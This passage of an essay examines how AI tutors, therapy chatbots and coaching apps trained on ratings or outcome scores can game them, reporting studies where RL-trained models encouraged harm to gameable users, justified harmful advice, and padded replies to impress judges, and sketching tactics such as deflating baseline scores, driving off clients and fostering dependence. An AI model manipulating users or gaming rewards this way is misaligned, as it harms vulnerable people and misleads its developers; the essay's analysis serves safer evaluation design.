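Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't have helped much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They also tried rewards that reached up to 10 steps ahead and saw no clear increase in harm. But training at that length was unstable, so we can infer little from this about what would happen with a better method.

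Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) followed this up in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* with 11 models of different sizes, and made half the users gameable. For each model, they measured how much more it encouraged harm in gameable users than in others. In the therapy setting, larger models targeted gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). In a setting where people asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice, larger models targeted gameable users more (0.81), although the only sign that a user was gameable was a message that sought approval. One model told a 23-year-old considering taking up smoking to stay thin for modeling that they would "be a fool not to try".

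To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also stated that the user was vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond with more care when told that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting hints of vulnerability. This matters for tutoring and health coaching, where the model mostly has only hints.

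The protection in the therapy setting seems to come from safety training rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best- and ten worst-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could still have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model that almost never writes a harmful reply would rarely have one to learn from.

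Simulated users gave lower ratings to replies that recommended seeing a professional, which gave even the safer models an undesirable incentive to avoid such recommendations. The users gave higher ratings to replies that asked questions, so models could also raise their scores honestly. All the users in both studies were language models, and Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that larger models are safe therapists.

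### Looking skillful to a judge

A model trained on expert approval can learn to impress the expert instead of helping the client. *Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model to question patients, scoring each message on eight criteria. Early in training, the model sometimes repeated empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but told the patient very little. The researchers noticed this because they read roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

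A developer who spots a trick like this can add a penalty for it. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching and point out that it works only if someone can detect the bad behavior. The patch can also remove something useful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes a penalty for counseling replies that explain why a symptom matters when the client didn't ask. Such explanations may well be padding, but a client who is afraid of dogs probably won't ask why avoiding them keeps the fear going, and she needs to know before she agrees to exposure.

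### An exam and a questionnaire

Ratings and approval are opinions, so persuasion can obviously raise them. Outcome measures differ in how well they resist it.

Suppose a tutor convinces a girl that it is the best teacher she has ever had, and she then sits a fractions exam without it. Her admiration may make her try harder, but she still has to work out ½ + ⅓ correctly. To raise her score without teaching her what fractions are, the tutor would have to drill the kinds of question that usually come up. If eight out of ten questions always ask her to add two fractions, it could teach her that procedure and skip the rest. This is poor teaching, but she can add fractions afterwards, and a developer can expose the gaps by changing the questions.

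Suppose a depression questionnaire asks a client to rate how much nine problems, such as poor sleep, have bothered her lately, from 0 to 3. She honestly marks 2 for each, for a total of 18. Over the next few weeks, an AI counselor tells her that everyone sleeps badly, that dwelling on symptoms prolongs them, and that it would be so proud to see her score come down. If she then marks 1 for each, her total halves, although she sleeps and feels no better. The average fall in depression scores among Therabot's users was about as large. Therabot was trained by imitation, so it wasn't rewarded for lowering scores, but a developer who looked only at the totals couldn't tell the two cases apart.

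The developer can't discount every change in how a client judges her symptoms, because treatment often works by changing her judgment. Depressed people tend to judge themselves too harshly, and a cognitive behavioral therapist helps them question those judgments. A client who has the same painful thoughts but is less troubled by them may have recovered. Exams avoid this problem because nobody has to decide whether a change of opinion counts as learning.

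Trials of human therapists offer some reassurance. If therapy mainly talked people into reporting fewer symptoms, their own reports should show more benefit than clinicians' ratings. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* pooled 91 randomized trials and found that self-reports showed a smaller benefit, by 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.10 when the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy. But nobody had trained these therapists to lower a questionnaire score over thousands of conversations. Clinicians also rely partly on what patients tell them, so a persuaded patient could raise both measures of benefit.

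Simulated clients could be made harder to persuade. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) rewards a chatbot for moving a simulated user toward a target state, but trains the user to resist unless the change is justified. The user loses more reward the further it moves, and also gains or loses reward depending on whether a judge finds its response rational. Suppose the user loses 0.5 for giving in, and the judge adds 1 for a rational response and subtracts 1 for an irrational one. When the chatbot has good reasons, giving in scores 0.5 and refusing scores −1. When it doesn't, giving in scores −1.5 and refusing scores 1. The user therefore learns to give in only to good reasons, provided the judge can recognize them. If the judge wrongly accepts the counselor's claim that dwelling on symptoms prolongs them, the simulated client will learn to accept it too.

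### Starting scores, dropouts and dependence

Even when the final measure is honest, a system may be able to inflate the calculated benefit by distorting another number in the formula. Rewarding improvement, for example, gives it an incentive to lower the starting score. Suppose a pupil would get 50 percent of the questions right before tutoring and 62.5 percent after it. Under Macina and colleagues' formula, her gain is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. If the tutor got her to rush the first test and score only 25 percent, her gain would double to 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5 without any extra learning. Macina and colleagues prevent this by measuring the starting score before the tutor says anything. An AI counselor that conducts its own first interview could likewise encourage a client to describe herself at her worst, so someone else should take the first measurement.

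Like final ratings, an average among people who finish leaves out anyone who quit. Suppose ten people start counseling. Eight would improve by 6 points, one would stay the same, and one would get 4 points worse, for an average improvement of 4.4. If the counselor is curt with the last two and they leave, the average among those who finish rises to 6. If the developer counts everyone who leaves as unchanged, the average is 4.8, still above 4.4 because the client who would have gotten worse now counts as zero. Counting each of them as 4 points worse would make the average 4.0, so driving them off would no longer raise it. But the counselor would then be rewarded for keeping clients who would do better elsewhere. The best solution is to measure the people who leave as well. Schools do this almost automatically, because every pupil takes the exam whether or not she used the tutor.

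Dependence distorts the result in a different way. Suppose a man walks 5,000 steps a day before he uses either of two coaching apps.

| Coach | Steps while using the app | Steps after it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a habit | 6,500 | 6,000 |
| Builds dependence | 7,000 | 4,500 |

If the reward is the number of steps he takes while using the app, the second coach scores 500 higher. Subtracting the steps he takes without the app, to isolate its contribution, widens the gap. The first coach then scores 500 and the second 2,500, because making him less able to walk on his own counts as a benefit. Micro-randomized trials have a similar weakness when they compare steps after a prompt with steps when no prompt was sent. If the reward is instead the change in his steps from before he had the app to after it is gone, the first coach scores 1,000 and the second −500.

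### How independent the outcomes are

Tutoring has the most independent outcomes of the three kinds of help. A school can write the exam, have someone else mark it, and keep the tutor out of the room. Health coaching comes next. A wristband counts steps whatever the wearer thinks of the app, and a nurse can measure blood pressure, but coaches often depend on what people report about diet, sleep and stress. Therapy has the least independent outcomes because it relies most on the client's own account.

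The order can change with the goal. A therapist treating a fear of dogs can measure progress by bringing in a dog and seeing how close the client will go. But if a tutor's aim is to make a pupil feel confident about math, persuasion can raise its main outcome as easily as it can raise a mood score.

Therapy outcomes most need support from other evidence. One option is to have somebody other than the counselor follow up with the client. A client who understated her symptoms to please a chatbot has less reason to do so three months after their last conversation. But follow-up won't correct a false belief she still holds, as the continued high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data suggest.

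An informant, such as a client's husband, can say whether she gets out of bed and sees her friends. But disagreement between informants and clients doesn't prove manipulation. According to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*, older depressed people consistently report milder symptoms than observers see, and chronically depressed patients often notice improvement later than their clinicians do. Patients' and clinicians' ratings at the start of a trial often share only about 25 percent of their variance (a correlation of about 0.5).

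*The contributions of focused attention and open monitoring in mindfulness-based cognitive therapy* notes that people are more likely to disclose depression and bad effects of treatment on a form than face to face, and recommends that researchers combine several kinds of measure. Replacing clients' reports with interviews would therefore be a mistake, even though a counselor can influence what clients report. How a developer combines the measures affects whether manipulation raises the reward. Suppose a client's questionnaire score improves by 9 points, but a clinician who doesn't know about her treatment sees an improvement equivalent to 2. If the reward is the average, 5.5, the counselor can still raise it by persuading the client to report more improvement. If the reward is the smaller of the two improvements, persuading her doesn't raise it unless the clinician is misled too, but the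 counselor would get little reward when clients recover in ways a clinician can't see.

Behavioral records, such as days at work or walks in the park, depend less on the client's opinion of herself. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) takes a related approach to chatbots, predicting several kinds of user behavior at several delays instead of a single reaction. If people send more messages but do less of something else that matters, the developer can see the conflict and change the reward. A counselor could still raise the number of days at work by pressing a client to return before she is ready, so these records are useful mainly alongside her own account.

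The most direct check for dependence is a withdrawal test, which measures people after they have gone without the system for a while. An unaided exam is a short withdrawal test, although a pupil who knows she will have the tutor back tomorrow may not learn to plan her own revision. A health coach could stop sending messages for a month while the user's wristband keeps recording activity. Suddenly removing a therapy chatbot could hurt someone who relies on it, so a developer would have to reduce access gradually, with her consent and another source of help available. Her symptoms might also rise briefly because she misses a chatbot that helped her, so measuring her again a few months later would help show whether she can manage without it.

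## Tests that separate help from manipulation

A withdrawal test can show that a client manages without a chatbot, but the chatbot may still have manipulated her. Knowing how her preferences changed isn't enough to tell whether it did. In a formal model of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want to see them once they had convinced him. They note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. For example, few people would object if piano lessons made Bob love an instrument he had disliked. Telling such cases apart requires looking at how the influence works.

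### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most definitions into three groups.

Some say that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine, but few real tactics skip thought completely. A looser definition that covers every nonrational influence includes too much. It would cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which can put someone off cigarettes without telling him anything new and aren't obviously manipulative. It would also cover exposure therapy, since a woman who is afraid of dogs may already know that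 most dogs are harmless.

Others treat manipulation as trickery, which gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Iago does this when he makes Othello suspect his wife, and so does anyone who makes another person feel undeserved guilt. But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't tricking them, because they know what he wants.

Nagging better fits the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. A doctor applies such pressure by letting a patient see that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he plants a handkerchief to mislead him. Most writers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

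*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The usual counterexample is an obvious guilt trip. Susser and his coauthors suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of some, but a teenager who nags openly isn't trying to hide anything.

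Noggle has since proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, in which the person either adopts a faulty belief or emotion or gives in to pressure against her better judgment. A man with the flu who goes for a walk to save a 200-day streak on his coaching app makes the second kind of mistake if he thinks he should be in bed. But pressure may not always cause a mistake, since parents who buy the phone to get some peace may be choosing sensibly.

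*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four marks of manipulation instead of a single definition, and each mark has counterexamples.

| Mark | Meaning | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the reward in training | A system that orders math exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe about math |
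| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how to reach an objective | A model can copy a guilt trip from a transcript without planning anything |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | A pupil may not know why her tutor spreads practice over six days |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | A teacher may trick a student into a course that opens up new careers |

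The exercise system and the spaced practice have one of the marks but are not manipulative, while the guilt trip and the trick about the course are manipulative but lack the mark beside them. Harm is also hard to measure because someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise. A pupil who spends a year with an AI tutor would have changed during that time anyway.

A rater therefore can't rely on any one definition, but she may not need to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem.

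### Five tests

The *consent test* asks whether the person agreed to the aim beforehand. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more math. But consent to an aim doesn't cover every method. Someone who asks a coach to get him walking hasn't agreed to let the coach shame him into it.

The *disclosure test* checks whether a method would still work if the person knew about it. Suppose 20 percent of users go for a walk on an ordinary evening, and a message from their coaching app raises this to 30 percent. If the app explains what the message is meant to do and the figure falls only to 29 percent, the method hardly depends on concealment. If it falls to 21 percent, nearly all the effect depended on users not knowing the message's purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026)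 studies an interface that reveals a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users, and measures changes in their beliefs to see whether the disclosure counteracts the influence. A developer could use a similar design to test whether the benefit of an honest method survives an explanation.

An influence can pass this test and still be manipulative. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die, and the wording may still influence some of them after the surgeon explains its effect. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are being manipulated isn't enough to neutralize it, because they must also understand who is doing it, how and why. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

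The *endorsement test* is whether the person approves of the change afterward, and would still approve if they knew how it came about. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest combining later approval with a question asked in advance, such as how much time someone would like to spend on Facebook next month. They acknowledge that companies have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, and that acting on others may be unethical.

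Help passes the *independence test* if the person can do more without the helper than she could before the help began. None of the definitions requires this, but the test can detect a tactic on Noggle's list: making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. The test should therefore cover the person's judgment as well as her skills. For example, a client may learn to walk happily past dogs and still feel unable to choose a holiday without asking her chatbot.

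The last test is *who gains*. A paid therapist gains from therapy, so a benefit to the helper proves little by itself. A more revealing question is whether the helper would lose out if the person got better and left. A benefit to the person doesn't rule out manipulation either. Susser and his coauthors argue that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it makes it harder for people to understand themselves. They compare it to the sudden disappearance of a bad habit that someone has fought all his life. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about why it happened. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must provide evidence of it.

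### Why later approval isn't enough

A test of later approval can recognize help that people dislike at first. The woman who hated the dog video, for example, may be grateful in the spring. But the test can also favor a system that changes what people want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does that better than constantly encouraging her. She ends up eating badly and sincerely approves of the result, although it might have horrified her at the start.

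People can come to approve of a change they didn't want even when nobody has manipulated them. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines someone who loves life without children and expects to be unhappy as a parent. Suppose all the evidence shows that after having a child, they will think parenthood is the best way to live. Maximizing satisfaction then means having the child, but also giving up the present self for one with different preferences. The parent's later approval would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the earlier preference was a mistake. In the discussion after Paul's talk, Molly Crockett added that people also come to prefer the things they choose.

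Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people might be happy whichever way they make a life-changing decision, so a legal test of whether they are better off by their own judgment may give no single answer. Later approval then provides little evidence about how someone influenced the decision. Suppose 90 percent of people approve of their decision after honest advice and 85 percent after manipulation. If a reviewer initially considers the two equally likely, a person's approval raises the probability of honest advice only from 50 to about 51 percent.

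Judging an AI's influence only by the person's original preferences doesn't work either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he arrives, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Consent given on the first day has the same weakness, because a client may not yet understand what he is agreeing to or refusing.

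The philosopher Agnes Callard calls trying to acquire values you don't yet have *aspiration*. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she gives the example of a student who takes a class to appreciate a kind of music more. The value of the music would be the best reason to go, but the student can't see it yet. She may go for a reason that she knows isn't quite the right one, such as wanting to share a friend's interest. Callard calls this a *proleptic reason* and thinks it can be rational to act on one.

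In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how a person can change her own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, she is only working out who she already was. If they don't, the change doesn't seem to be her own doing. Callard answers that a person's current values can depend on the values she is working toward. According to *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard also rejects the idea that such a person decides once to be changed and the rest follows by itself.

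If Callard is right, the tests should also cover what the person does during the change. The music student takes part in becoming someone who loves the music, because she practices listening, disagrees with her teacher, and can drop the class. Alice had set herself a goal, and her assistant gradually weakened her commitment to it. A tutor or therapist can't explain the full value of the result in advance, but can explain the next step and ask again whether the person wants to continue as they come to understand more. Asking Alice afterward whether she is satisfied is less useful than asking whether she would still approve if she knew that the assistant had soothed her worries because this was an easier way to satisfy her.

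### Five cases

The results depend on details, so the table assumes a particular version of each case:

- A therapist explains exposure to the woman who is afraid of dogs, and she agrees to try it.
- An AI tutor that knows the answer tells a pupil, "I'm stuck too. What would you try?"
- A counselor uses motivational interviewing with a man whose doctor sent him because of his drinking.
- A doctor gives a patient with back pain a sugar pill and says only that many people feel better after taking it.
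- A walking app warns its user every evening that he is about to lose his streak.

The entries are judgments about these versions, not measurements.

| Case | Agreed to the aim? | Works if disclosed? | Would approve, knowing how it worked? | More able without the helper? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure therapy | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Client |
| Tutor feigning ignorance | Usually | Partly | Probably, with some annoyance | Yes, if she learns the method | Pupil |
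| Motivational interviewing | Not at first | Probably | If the reasons still seem his own | Perhaps a little | Client |
| Encouraging placebo | To pain relief, but not to a placebo | Perhaps | Some patients would | No | Patient, and a doctor who wants a quick visit |
| Streak reminders | To walking more | Yes | Depends on how he feels about the pressure | Often not | User and company |

Exposure does well on every test, although it would probably get the lowest same-day rating of the five. The other four cases are harder to judge.

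The streak reminder is more open than the tutor's lie, but it seems more worrying. The user knows about the streak and why the app mentions it, so the reminder may not be manipulative under the hidden-influence definition. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar practice at Uber, which reminded drivers who were trying to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. They say such practices exploit people's desire to keep making progress but don't necessarily manipulate them, since many understand what is going on. The reminder may still fail the independence test, because if the man walks only to save his streak, he may stop once he breaks it. The app could pause the streak when he is ill and phase out the reminders once he walks without them. A company that refuses to do either probably cares more about getting him to return to the app than about getting him to walk.

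The feigned ignorance fails because of one false sentence that the tutor doesn't need. The tutor could say, "Pretend I've never seen a fraction. How would you explain this to me?" The pupil would do the same thinking without being deceived. An older pupil may treat the original line as a game, where trickery usually isn't wrong, but a younger one may believe it. If she later finds out, she may stop believing the tutor when it says it really is unsure. Noggle discusses a man who manipulates a friend into not returning to an abusive partner. Even if he is justified overall, it would have been better to help her in some other way. That reasoning applies more strongly to a tutor that can get the same benefit honestly.

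Everything the doctor says about the placebo may be true. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people can manipulate with true statements that have false implications, and the implication here is that the pill contains medicine. If the patient agrees beforehand to try a placebo, as the American Medical Association requires, the problems with consent and disclosure mostly disappear. The pill still doesn't make her more independent, but she asked for less pain, not a new skill. Similarly, a man with memory loss may always need an app to remind him to take his pills. Independence matters most when the person came to learn something, or when the helper has made them less able than before.

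Motivational interviewing raises the most difficult question about consent. The counselor wants the man to drink less before he has decided to, and steers the conversation toward his own reasons for doing so. She could tell him this openly and add that the decision is his. Many such clients already half want to change, which makes them somewhat like Callard's music student. A chatbot could use the same technique to lead a hesitant customer toward an expensive subscription, and he too would hear himself giving his own reasons. But he never asked for help deciding to buy, and the company would gain from his decision.

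Counting the tests passed would hide these differences. It is more useful to ask whether the helper could pass the failed test by changing its method, and how much of the benefit would remain. The tutor could probably drop the lie without losing any of the benefit. If an app's users walk less as soon as the evening warnings stop, its benefit depended on pressure.

### What raters can judge, and when

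A rater who sees a single message can apply much of the disclosure test. She can write a sentence that reveals the message's purpose and ask whether the message would still work if the user read that sentence too. "I'm asking you to watch this because avoiding dogs keeps the fear going" makes the request easier to accept, while "I'm telling you I'll be lonely so that you won't log off" would stop the appeal from working. She can also spot false statements, undeserved guilt and invented deadlines. Because she doesn't have to wait for results, her score could be part of the expert approval used in training. But she has to guess the purpose, so a model trained on her scores could learn to attach a good explanation to every request.

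Other features appear only over a session or a whole course. In motivational interviewing, the counselor may be accurate each time she repeats one of the man's reasons for drinking less, but a rater has to read the whole session to see that she never repeats his reasons for continuing to drink. To check consent, the rater needs the first conversation, where the counselor and client agreed on the aim, and later ones where the client could have changed it. The independence test requires a measurement from before the help began and a withdrawal test. Transcripts alone can't show who benefits.

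Only the person can say whether they endorse how an AI system changed them, and only after the change has happened. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that people may agree that a system changed them because they were asked a leading question, and that they may be mistaken about how the system works. An interviewer who doesn't work for the developer could first explain the system's methods in plain words and then ask an open question.

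Recording users' goals in advance would make it easier to tell help from manipulation. Suppose a man tells his walking app in January that he wants to manage without it by March, and he is still using it every day in June. An interviewer can show him what he said in January, explain how the streak reminders worked, and ask whether he is happy with the result. A yes would be much better evidence that the app helped him than a thumbs-up. But if the developer then uses his answer as a reward, training would again reward the app for changing his mind about what he wanted.
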